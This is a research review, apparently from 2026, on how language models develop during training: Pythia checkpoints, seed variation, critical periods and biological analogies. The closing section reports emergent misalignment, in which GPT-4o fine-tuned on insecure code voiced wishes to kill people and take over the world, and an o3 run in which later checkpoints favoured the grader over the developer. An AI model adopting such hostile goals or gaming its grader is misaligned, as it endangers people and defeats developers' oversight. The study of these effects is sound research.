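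Across the large matrices in Wang and colleagues' experiments, about 6% of the measurements on small groups of weights were much more predictable than the rest. Most of these groups changed over training. In Pythia-70M, the query, key and value weights became more predictable from around step 50,000, close to when the smoothed loss was lowest, but the researchers stress that matching times do not establish a cause. Their measurements begin at step 7,000, too late to cover the formation of the first induction heads.

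In *Finite-Size Gradient Transport in Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang and Du (2026) summarise training with a method from the physics of avalanches. They take a model's gradients, or the differences between two checkpoints, and assign one value to each node of a random graph. Nodes whose values exceed a threshold pass part of them to their neighbours, until no value is above the threshold. The size of the avalanche is the total number of times nodes pass on a value, and it grows roughly as N^D, where N is the number of weights.

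In earlier work on small grokking tasks, D crossed 1 around the time the network generalised. In the Pythia and Pico-LM families of language models, D stayed close to 1 for most of training, so it doesn't mark any transition there. Other measures, such as how long the avalanches last, did distinguish the two families. But Wang and Du used gradients for Pico-LM and checkpoint differences for Pythia, so it is hard to tell whether the contrast comes from the models themselves.

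Song and colleagues use a map with two coordinates. For a given document and layer, let δ be the difference between the document's average token vector and the average over other documents, and let C be the covariance matrix of the token vectors within the document. The coordinates are

u = ‖δ‖² / √(tr C²) and d = (tr C)² / tr C²,

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first measures how easily one can tell documents apart. The second is the effective number of directions in which a document's tokens vary. Two directions with equal variance give d = 2, while variances of 9 and 1 give only 100/82 ≈ 1.2.

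As a document passes through the layers of a model, it traces a path on this map. In eight trained models from five families, the paths ended in the same small region, at about u = 1.1 and d = 117. In most of 156 models with random weights, the paths drifted away from that region.

Song and colleagues then followed Pythia-1.4B through 19 checkpoints. At step 256, almost no deep-layer positions were inside the region occupied by trained models, but by step 512 the vast majority were. They interpret this change as a phase transition, which here means a jump in a measured curve. A strict boundary can exaggerate such a jump, but a second quantity that doesn't use the boundary also changed. Early in training, the movement from one layer to the next partly continued in the direction of the previous one, but by step 512 this tendency had almost disappeared.

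The second quantity is also necessary because the untrained model's deep layers happened to lie in the same region at step 0, so position on the map alone would have grouped it with the trained models. In most Pythia models, the jump comes shortly before induction heads form, but Song and colleagues did not test whether the two are connected. No one can tell from the public checkpoints how sudden the jump was, because there are none between steps 256 and 512.

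## Do different runs and model sizes develop alike?

Language models broadly learn the same things at about the same time, but often with different components. Two models that differ only in their seed can end training with nearly the same accuracy on a task, even though one relies on a single attention head and the other on five. Some skills that appear in one run never appear in another. Finding a stage in one run is of little use for predicting another run that can skip it, and most of the results on Pythia so far come from a single run at each size.

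### Which runs researchers can compare

Pythia models come in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion weights. Each model has 154 checkpoints, saved at step 0, at powers of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens.

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, added nine runs at each of the five smallest sizes, for a total of ten seeds per size. A new seed changes both the initial weights and the data order. The training code shuffles documents before joining them into sequences, so no two runs train on the same sequences. Researchers therefore can't tell from these runs alone whether a difference between runs comes from the weights or the data. The release includes the shuffled data for every seed, so they can look up what each model was trained on between two checkpoints.

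Only a few other groups have trained the same language model repeatedly and kept intermediate checkpoints:

| Suite | Model sizes | Runs | Checkpoints per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia with PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | 10 per size | 154 |
| MultiBERTs | One BERT size | 25 | 28 for five runs, otherwise only the last |
| GPT-2 | 124M and 355M | 10 in total | 600 |
| Llama-2 | 7B | 10 | 21, not public |

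Newer open models are trained on far more text, but their first released checkpoints can come too late to show early changes. The 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about 20 times as many as Pythia. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues couldn't determine when it began to learn word forms, because its developers released no checkpoints from that period. In Pythia, the same change begins before 100 million tokens, or roughly step 48, so a suite with its first trained checkpoint at step 1,000 would not show when it began.

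### Gaps and faulty files

A 1,000-step gap between Pythia checkpoints covers 2.1 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw in-context learning improve between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia. Only one public Pythia checkpoint, at step 2,000, falls inside that range. At this spacing, a change that takes several hundred steps looks like a jump, and a structure that forms and dissolves between two checkpoints appears in neither.

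Some of the checkpoint files are also wrong. Wang and colleagues, who measured how predictable Pythia's weight changes are, found that the Pythia-1B checkpoint for step 116,000 contains weights from a different run. The weights at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly the same, so a plot of the change between checkpoints would show a jump and then an equal jump back, which could be mistaken for a short-lived transition. The file has been wrong since the weights were first uploaded, so Wang and colleagues excluded every measurement that used it.

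In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found a different fault in a widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B, where checkpoints with different labels have identical weights. In a developmental study, this could create a false plateau. Xun caught it by computing a fingerprint of each file and checking for repeats. That test would miss the fault in Pythia-1B, because the foreign weights appear only once, but comparing each checkpoint with both of its neighbours would catch it.

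### Ten seeds at five sizes

Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions began to improve around step 1,000 at every model size, except on tasks that were too hard for all the models. Final accuracy varied little between seeds. The only outliers among the 50 runs were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, which were also the only runs with sudden spikes in the loss.

Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

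κ = (p − c) / (1 − c),

where p is the share of questions on which two models agree and c is the share expected by chance. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. With four equally likely options, a kappa of 0.5 means that the models choose the same answer on 62.5% of questions. The early peak probably arose because all the models began with the same wrong default answer.

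The models' internal vectors developed similarly across model sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes to detect seven properties in these vectors, including parts of speech, sentiment and topic. Most scores rose quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, and the curves for different sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. However, this is a lenient test because the correlation pools all tasks and checkpoints. It will be high whenever the same tasks are easy for every model and scores improve over time, even if one size learns somewhat later than another.

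They also fitted hidden Markov models with five states to statistics of the weights, the method Hu and colleagues had used to find phases of training. Nearly all the runs went through the states in the same order. The average steps at which they changed state, leaving out the two unusual runs, were:

| Size | First change | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
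| 31M | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70M | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160M | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410M | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

In the four smaller sizes, the timing of each change between states differed by only a few thousand steps across seeds. But this is weak evidence for shared stages. In the 14M models, successive changes are evenly spaced, 33,000 to 36,000 steps apart, so the states may only divide up a steady drift that all the seeds share.

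The method picked out the two failing runs. Both entered the third state too early, long before their accuracy fell, and never reached the fourth. Among the ten 410M runs, the number of checkpoints spent in each state explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy. With only ten runs, though, a regression can explain that much largely by separating the two failures from the rest. At 160M, where no run failed, the states explained 3%. Van der Wal and colleagues also could not use the method to stop a bad run early, because reliable predictions needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

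### The same ability in different heads

In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the ten Pythia-160M runs for the attention heads responsible for four abilities. Each model has 144 heads. They paired prompts that require different answers and ran the model on one prompt from each pair. At the last token, they replaced the outputs of a chosen set of heads with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt. They called the set sufficient if the model then ranked the other prompt's answer above the original one in more than 90% of 1,000 pairs.

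All ten finished models were 91% to 99% accurate on indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. One head was sufficient in two runs, two heads in four runs and three heads in three. The smallest sufficient set found in the remaining run had five heads. To rule out smaller sets, He, Wu and colleagues tested each head individually and, where necessary, all 10,296 pairs.

Comparing the number of heads can exaggerate small differences, because a set that works on 89% of prompts fails while one that works on 91% passes. The success rates of single heads don't have this problem, and they varied even more across runs. In one run, replacing the best head alone switched the answer for 99.4% of the prompt pairs, but in another it did so for only 23.6%. Sufficient sets had two to four heads for subject-verb agreement and pronoun gender, but for induction the search found none with fewer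 than twelve.

The number of heads also changed within runs while accuracy stayed almost the same. He, Wu and colleagues compared 161 pairs of successive checkpoints whose accuracy differed by less than two percentage points, and the size of the smallest set of heads they found changed in 106 of them. In one run, accuracy stayed at or above 94% from step 20,000 onwards, but the success rate of the best single head fell from 93% to 29%. Some differences between finished models may therefore come from when training stopped rather than from lasting differences between seeds.

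Five models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained with different seeds, were more consistent. Each needed exactly two heads for the same task, though the original GPT-2 small needed three. So we can't judge from the variation in Pythia-160M how much seeds matter in general.

It is also unclear whether the ten Pythia models use different algorithms. The intervention changes heads only at the last token, so it tests only the final step of the computation. Tigges and colleagues found that different heads could take over the same role during a single run, and different heads might also fill the same role in different runs. Testing this would require comparing the earlier steps too, with enough prompts. When He, Wu and colleagues used only 100 prompts, their estimates were wrong in 12% of the cases they tested, implying that one fewer head would suffice. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate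 fell to 3.1%.

### Do neurons line up between seeds?

Two networks can arrange their inputs in the same way and still use different coordinates to describe them. Linear CKA ignores this difference. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, measured it directly:

1. Run two models on the same 627 sentences and record their residual streams.
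2. For each coordinate in one model, use some of the sentences to find the coordinate in the other that correlates with it most strongly.
3. Measure these correlations on the remaining sentences.
4. Rotate one model's space at random, which preserves all distances, and repeat the comparison.

If the coordinates were arbitrary, the rotation would make no difference. Across 12 comparisons with Pythia-160M, the rotation lowered the average correlation only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but the drop occurred in every comparison. A second Pythia-160M with a different seed had a higher correlation, about 0.30, and the rotation lowered it by a similar amount.

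The researchers then followed pairs of Pythia runs at five sizes through 29 checkpoints. The average advantage of the original coordinates rose from 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, to 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000, long after induction heads had formed. De Varda and colleagues suggest that the Adam optimiser may be partly responsible, since it scales the update to each weight separately. But an optimised rotation gave much better matches than the original coordinates, so a neuron in one run usually has no close counterpart in the other.

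### Skills that only some runs acquire

Averages over seeds can hide a split between runs that learn a skill and runs that don't. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers with 200 seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. None of the smallest models could do the task. Successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers in one series and two heads per layer in another, but they became the most common outcome only in larger models.

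A researcher who trains one model at each size may therefore see a sudden breakthrough because one run falls in the low cluster and the next in the high one, even if the chance of success is rising gradually. The average can mislead in the other direction. If 60% of runs score 100% and the rest score zero, the mean is 60%, which no run scored.

The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so they weren't caused by accuracy's strict pass-or-fail scoring.

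They found a similar split in grammar. They trained models with 80 seeds to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions. The training examples fitted both the English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a rule based on word order. They used new sentences to test which rule each model had learned. When 90% of the other training sentences favoured the English rule, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored zero. Three-layer models clustered around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently.

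Training a large model from scratch 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took the pretrained language model Qwen2.5, randomly reset its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the 0.5-billion-weight version split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it didn't give answers in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. All 80 runs of the 1.5-billion-weight version reached about that level or better. Runs of the same model size shared most of their starting weights, so they probably differ less than fully independent runs would.

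The runs' losses on the training data didn't split into groups, which helps reconcile these results with the stability of PolyPythias. Runs develop similar behavior where training directly rewards it, but they can diverge where several rules fit the training data equally well and differ only on new kinds of input.

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, but the same problem applies to training curves. If ten runs each acquire a skill suddenly but at different steps, their average curve rises gradually. Plotting the runs separately avoids this problem, but detecting rare outcomes takes many more seeds. If one run in 20 develops a certain behaviour, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten runs will show it.

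### From small models to large ones

Abilities seem to appear in much the same order across model sizes. Pythia models with 70 million and 12 billion weights begin to learn word forms similarly early in training. Tigges and colleagues found that several kinds of attention head emerge after similar numbers of training tokens across sizes. The unembedding matrix also changes most during the same early period in three Pythia models.

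Some of this agreement could come from the shared training recipe. All Pythia sizes use the same data and batch size, and their learning rate rises over the first 1,430 steps, a period called the warm-up. In their work on the unembedding, He and colleagues tested the effect of the warm-up by halving it for a 31-million-weight model. The model's unembedding features still typically peaked at the same checkpoint. They trained only one model this way, so a smaller shift could have gone unnoticed.

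Later development depends more on model size. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell in all the PolyPythias models except the largest, and it fell most in the smallest. Earlier studies that van der Wal and colleagues cite attribute this kind of decline to a mismatch between a small model's short internal vectors and the large vocabulary it must predict.

The components a model uses for a task also change with its size in no obvious order. He, Wu and colleagues tested three models from one family on recalling the capitals of countries, and all three were at least 99.9% accurate. The model with 1.5 billion weights needed two attention heads, while the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion weights each needed three.

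Evidence on whether larger models express their knowledge later in training is inconclusive. Xun compared six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints, measuring how often each model scored a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). Xun concludes that this ability develops later in larger models, but the models didn't improve in order of size. Scores passed 0.75 by step 16,000 in the 6.9B model and by step 32,000 in the 2.8B and 12B models, while the 1B model never reached 0.75. Xun's planned test also found no clear relation between size and when the ability appeared.

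The few comparisons with OLMo suggest that the order of development is more consistent across model families than the number of tokens at which each step happens. In Olmo 3, as in Pythia, learning of word forms levels off before the word vectors settle. The vectors settle after about 2 trillion tokens in Olmo 3 and 100 billion in Pythia, about a third of the way through training in both cases. The learning-rate schedule may explain this similarity, since it is longer in longer runs. In PolyPythias, the internal representations changed fastest around the end of the warm-up and then more slowly as the learning rate fell.

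The unembedding matrix of OLMo-2-7B changed most between steps 9,000 and 28,000, or 1% to 3% of the way through its main training phase. He et al. found the corresponding period at 0.4% to 1.1% in Pythia. However, the peak in change in OLMo wasn't clearly larger than chance would produce (p = 0.12). Nearly all the features behind the peak in Pythia-6.9B persisted once formed, whereas most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late.

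Almost all the evidence on how seeds affect the timing of development comes from Pythia models with at most 410 million weights, and no OLMo comparison here includes several seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues report that BERT models learn linguistic properties in similar phases, so the broad pattern is less likely to be peculiar to Pythia. There is no similar evidence from a second model family for the turnover of heads in the ten 160M runs or the late alignment of coordinates.

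## How far does the comparison with biological development hold?

The comparison holds best for the start of training. Experiments modelled on animal vision showed that poor data in the first epochs can do lasting damage to a network. Evolutionary biology also gives researchers a good reason to check whether a trained network still uses the structures they find in it. The comparison is much looser when it likens the role of data in a network's development to the role of genes in an embryo's.

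### Valleys and potentials

In 1957, the biologist Conrad Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys. The branches the ball takes determine whether the cell becomes, say, a muscle cell or a nerve cell. The valleys' steep sides return the ball to its course after a small push, just as embryos usually develop normally despite minor disturbances. Waddington drew the genes as pegs beneath the hillside, with ropes that pull the surface into shape.

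The mathematician René Thom developed a theory of such landscapes in a 1972 book. In Thom's catastrophe theory, a system settles at a minimum of a potential, which is a function whose shape depends on a few outside conditions. Take

V(x) = x⁴ + ax²,

where x is the state of the system and a is an outside condition. When a is positive, there is one valley, at x = 0. When a is negative, there are two, at x = ±√(−a/2), with a ridge between them. The valley splits at a = 0, where V = x⁴ and the minimum is degenerate because its curvature is zero.

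Hoogland and colleagues cite Waddington and Thom as motivation for their work on developmental stages. They treat training as noisy movement through a landscape, with the loss as a "governing potential encoding the data distribution". On this view, the data shape the loss landscape as genes shape Waddington's hillside.

The parallel with Thom is incomplete. The valley in the example splits because *a* changes, but in ordinary training the data distribution stays the same, so the landscape is fixed and only the network moves. Degeneracy also plays a different role. In the example, the LLC is 1/2 before and after the split and 1/4 only at the moment of splitting. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that they look at how degeneracy changes over a stage, whereas the mathematics of such splits deals more with degeneracy at the boundary. Finding stages with different LLCs therefore doesn't confirm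 Thom's account.

Psychologists applied catastrophe theory to neural networks long before developmental interpretability began. In 1996, Maartje Raijmakers and colleagues tested a small network that learned to predict which way a balance scale would tip, a task on which children seem to progress in stages. They found no evidence of stage transitions in the network.

### Critical periods

A critical period is a time early in life when poor sensory input can permanently impair a skill. A kitten that grows up with one eye closed may never see well with that eye, even after it opens. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10:

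1. For the first t epochs, they shrank every 32×32 picture to 8×8 pixels and enlarged it again, which blurred it.
2. They then trained the network for 160 more epochs on clear pictures.
3. They compared its accuracy with that of a network that had only the 160 clear epochs.

If the training images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained without blur, and its final error was up to three times as high. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. The network was most sensitive around epoch 30, and blur late in training had little or no effect.

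Other kinds of bad data were less harmful. Networks recovered fully from training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels. Achille and colleagues point out that adult humans can also adapt to an inverted view of the world. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them. The researchers think this is because a network learns from blurred pictures that pictures have no fine detail, but learns nothing about pictures from noise.

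To explain the timing, Achille and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how much a network's predictions change when its weights do. For a small change δw, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δw·Fδw, where F is the Fisher information matrix. They tracked its trace,

tr F = E‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²,

where x is a training image and y is a label sampled from the network's own predictions.

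The trace rose rapidly at first and fell once accuracy began to level off, and sensitivity to blur followed a similar curve. In a normally trained network, the middle layers had the most Fisher information. After 100 epochs of blur, the top layers had the most, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the pictures became clear. Achille and colleagues concluded that a network forms strong connections early and then loses the ability to rearrange them.

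The trace can also fall simply because the network becomes more confident, whether or not it could still rearrange its connections. For example, in a two-class model with a single weight w that gives one class probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w), the Fisher information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99.

A later experiment suggests that much of the damage comes from the decline in the learning rate during training. In the main experiment, the rate fell by 3% per epoch, so by epoch 60 it was 16% of its initial value. *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the damage from early blur, then greatly reduced it by resetting the learning rate to its initial value when the blur ended.

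Achille and colleagues had already found a critical period with a constant learning rate, which they took as evidence against this explanation. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the initial rate in the main experiment, so that network may also have been learning too slowly to recover. How critical the period is seems to depend heavily on the learning rate, which the researcher chooses.

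Some of the effect probably comes from depth. In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) found critical periods in deep linear networks that combine several sources of input, but not in shallow ones. Suppose a path through the network multiplies one source by a₁ and then by a₂. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so if both are still near zero because the source was useless at first, the path grows very slowly once the source becomes useful. By the time it has grown, the network may already rely on another source. A path with a single weight avoids this delay because its gradient has no such factor.

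*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) also links the effect to competition between sources. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives a more sceptical account, attributing the effect to "manufactured defects" in one half of the network, for which the other half compensates. On this account, the effect is real but needs no biological explanation.

Biology also doesn't clearly predict that early blur should be harmful. Humans start life with immature vision, and according to *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations* (2025), the lack of detail helps the brain combine information over larger areas and form more robust representations of objects. This could have been a reason to expect early blur to help the network.

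### Leftovers from earlier training

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra draws on evolution instead of embryology. Saphra warns that researchers who study only finished models tend to tell just-so stories, finding a pattern that makes sense to them and assuming that the model depends on it.

Evolution suggests several explanations for a structure that has no apparent function in a trained network. The structure may have lost its function during training, which would make it vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have mattered only because a later structure depended on it, or it may be a side effect that never had a function.

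Saphra gives an example from fine-tuned text classifiers. Models trained with different seeds fell into clusters that generalised differently. The clusters could have been separate end points, or one could have contained slow runs that had yet to reach the other. The final models alone could not show which was true, so Saphra and colleagues checked earlier checkpoints. They found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, while some others moved to the better cluster.

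Saphra accepts that causal claims also require interventions, and that some simple claims, such as which property a neuron responds to, don't require any training history.

The checkpoint at step 0 is especially useful as a control, because if a method finds the same structure before training, the network can't have learned it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that many interpretability methods can give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish.

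Researchers have tested the idea of vestigial structures most directly on neurons in image classifiers that respond mainly to one class, such as cats. In an interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra said that preventing these neurons from forming actually improves performance. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, found that this depends on when the prevention starts. They measured a neuron's selectivity as

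(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average response to its favourite class and r is its average response to all the others. Responses of 3 and 1 give a selectivity of 0.5.

Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch, then fell within a few epochs everywhere except in the last layers. Ranadive and colleagues then added a strong penalty on selectivity in the earlier layers. Final accuracy was much lower when the penalty applied from the start, but almost normal when it began after one epoch or later. The selective neurons in the finished network therefore seem to be left over from something that helped it learn.

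Selective neurons weren't essential even at the start of training. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty on selectivity after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over more than 20 epochs. A much weaker penalty made little difference even when applied from the beginning. Ablating selective neurons did more harm early in training than later, but ablating random neurons did more harm at every epoch. Ranadive and colleagues don't know how early selectivity helps.

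### Are circuits units of selection?

If structures can compete, persist and disappear, one might treat circuits as the units of selection. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began *Slouching Towards Interpretability* with this idea, called "circuit Darwinism", in which some circuits might even influence training in ways that preserve them. While working on the essay, CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that it left the hard part, defining a circuit, unresolved. The idea's predictions change greatly depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. The essay suggests working backwards by looking for parts of the network that survive or disappear together.

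Whether a circuit survives training can depend on how we define it. In Pythia, for example, one attention head can take over another's role during training. The circuit then survives if we define it by its computation, but not if we define it by its heads.

Gradient descent does resemble natural selection mathematically, but at the level of whole networks. Take many copies of a network with weights w, and give every weight a small random mutation with variance σ². If each copy leaves offspring in proportion to exp(−L), where L is its loss, the average weights in the next generation are approximately

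w − σ²∇L(w).

This is a step of gradient descent with η = σ². However, selection here acts on complete sets of weights. A real training run has only one network, and its circuits don't reproduce. The gradient changes each circuit's weights according to their effect on a shared loss, which also depends on the rest of the network.

Saphra's slogan for AI adapts Theodosius Dobzhansky's saying that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) objects that Dobzhansky's saying leaves out how natural selection's trial and error works. Saying that gradient descent selected a circuit likewise leaves out how that selection works.

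### What corresponds to the genes?

A genome is a short inherited programme that natural selection has refined over many generations. Kerstjens and Zador's *Could a computer scientist build a brain?* puts its size at about 1 gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, and the number of neurons in a human brain at roughly 10 billion. That is less than one bit per neuron, which is too little to list all the connections. According to The Transmitter's *The genome offers a recipe, not a blueprint, for the brain* (2026), genes set the rules and much of the remaining structure forms through self-organisation.

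Training data are very unlike a genome because they are much larger than the network they shape. Pythia's 300 billion tokens take up about 600 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the weights of the largest Pythia model take up about 24 gigabytes. The training code is a closer match. It is short, it specifies the architecture and the learning rule but not the final weights, and developers reuse and improve it from one model to the next.

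Researchers also compare the data to different things in biology. Data correspond to genes in the landscape analogy and to what an animal sees in the critical-period experiments. Wang and colleagues, who found the spacing fin, compare token sequences to cells and susceptibilities to gene expression, meaning how active each gene is. Evidence for one of these comparisons doesn't support the others.

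Another problem with Waddington's picture is that an embryo's cells share a genome but roll into different valleys, whereas a network is a single point in its landscape. Attention heads start out alike and specialise, as cells do, but each head's weights are only some of that point's coordinates, so a head isn't a separate ball on the hillside.

Networks are also much easier to experiment on. Biologists have to infer a developmental landscape from how cells behave, while anyone with a network's weights and data can estimate its loss and gradient at any point. Researchers can also copy a checkpoint exactly, change one thing in the copy and compare it with the original. They can therefore test directly whether an idea from biology applies to networks, instead of relying on the resemblance.

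### Predictions and borrowed names

The comparison has worked best for critical periods, because the experiments on kittens suggested what to change in a network, when to change it and what to measure. The idea of vestigial structures also led to a clear test, since such a structure should matter more early in training than at the end.

Other claimed successes are weaker. A comment in *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* notes that networks trained on a new task often lose circuits for the old one, much as species lose structures that a new environment makes useless. But researchers already knew that networks forget, so the comparison did not predict this. Some transformers also learn general solutions and then lose them, which fits the same pattern, but the trade-off between loss and LLC explains more about when this happens than the comparison with evolution does.

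Biologists look for genes whose activity rises and falls together, because such genes often work together. In the embryology study, Wang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to attention heads. They also call the first principal component of their map the anterior–posterior axis and the second the dorsal–ventral axis. In an animal, these axes run from head to tail and from back to belly, but on the map the names only label the directions in which susceptibilities vary most.

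## What happens during fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

After pre-training, developers train a language model further so that it follows instructions, solves problems and refuses harmful requests. This post-training can change the model's behaviour well beyond what the new data cover. Large models fine-tuned on insecure code sometimes become hostile on unrelated topics, usually after they have learned most of the coding task. In a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's model o3, later checkpoints more often favoured the grader over the developer when the two conflicted. Researchers have better evidence for these changes in behaviour than for any matching change inside the networks.

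### A short run on a trained model

Fine-tuning is far shorter than pre-training. Pythia's pre-training took 143,000 steps. Two experiments on emergent misalignment are described in most detail below; one took about 40 steps and the other about 700 per round of training. Even the 700-step round is shorter than the gap between neighbouring Pythia checkpoints for most of pre-training. Fine-tuning also starts with a model that already has induction heads and many other circuits, and it can change how much the model relies on them without building anything new.

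Many experiments also restrict how the weights can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, called an adapter. In the smallest version, with rank 1, the adapter consists of two vectors a and b, and the output for an input x becomes

Wx + s(a·x)b,

where s is a fixed scale. The adapter can only add more or less of the single direction b. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, that means training 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million.

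Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token loss from pre-training. Reinforcement learning (RL) replaces it with a reward. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader scores them. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer out of four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. The update then makes each answer more or less likely in proportion to its advantage.

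In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own training examples, so the data change whenever the weights do and there is no fixed loss landscape. The work on the mouse and the cheese used regret instead of the loss. The reward also does not constrain anything the grader does not score. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Koller, 2026) proves that RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program can check the answers, permits unlimited drift towards strange language in a model's written reasoning, while supervised fine-tuning does not. In experiments, the drift appeared on new reasoning tasks that the base model could not already do.

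The weights may follow a simple path during reinforcement learning. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-1 part of the weight change accounts for over 99% of the gain in reasoning performance, and that this part grows linearly during training. Extrapolating from early checkpoints retained more than 96% of the performance. These findings cover only reasoning performance, so a rarer behaviour could still appear suddenly along the same path.

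### Broad misalignment from narrow data

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. Its answers to unrelated questions then expressed a willingness to kill people and a wish to take over the world, although the training data contained nothing of the kind. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not do this. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. Its size depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley's team had picked for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

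### Does the learned direction turn suddenly?

Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2025 with a single rank-1 adapter, which let them follow one vector through training. Let v(t) be that vector at step t. They measured how sharply its path bends by taking the cosine of the angle between

v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t).

A vector moving in a straight line gives −1, a right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarises their finding that the adapter learned the direction for misalignment within a narrow window of steps, in several model families and sizes. "Phase transition" here means a sudden change in the training dynamics.

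The same summary covers work by Lukas Arnold and Johannes Lörch, who studied the model's behaviour with order parameters. In physics, an order parameter is a quantity that differs between two phases, such as magnetisation, which a magnet loses when it gets hot enough. They found that the behaviour changed some time after the size of the gradient had peaked, so dating the transition from the gradient alone would place it too early.

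In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the sudden turn but could not do so reliably. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, and also ran the phases in the opposite order. Every 25 steps, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and had another model score them.

During the first risky phase, the bend in the rank-1 adapter's path spiked at about step 200, but misalignment didn't rise at the same time. In later phases, the measure rose and fell many times, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The gradient also had no clear peak, apart from one near step 200 that the researchers regard as spurious.

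Some of those waves may be noise. If a vector only jitters around one point, both differences contain the same v(t), so in a space with many dimensions their cosine is about +0.5, which looks like a sharp turn. Rao and colleagues left out steps with very small movements, but this helps only if their cut-off is larger than the jitter. They also seem to compare the path of the rank-1 adapter with misalignment rates from runs with rank-32 adapters, so they could have missed a real match.

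A rank-1 adapter learns only one output direction, so a turn in that direction is easy to see. Full fine-tuning changes many directions at once and may have no comparable turn, so Turner and colleagues' result may not extend to it. Rao and colleagues used one model and mainly one dataset. Their results cast doubt on the turn as a general marker of misalignment, but they don't overturn the finding for the models in which Turner and colleagues observed it.

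The repeated phases also showed that differences in answer length can mislead studies of how to reverse misalignment. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice sharply reduced the misalignment rate, and the model stayed aligned even through the second round of risky advice. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round. They attribute most of the apparently rapid and lasting recovery to the difference in length. They did reproduce emergent misalignment itself, so their criticism is about how robust it is and what happens inside the model.

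### Learning the task before the misalignment

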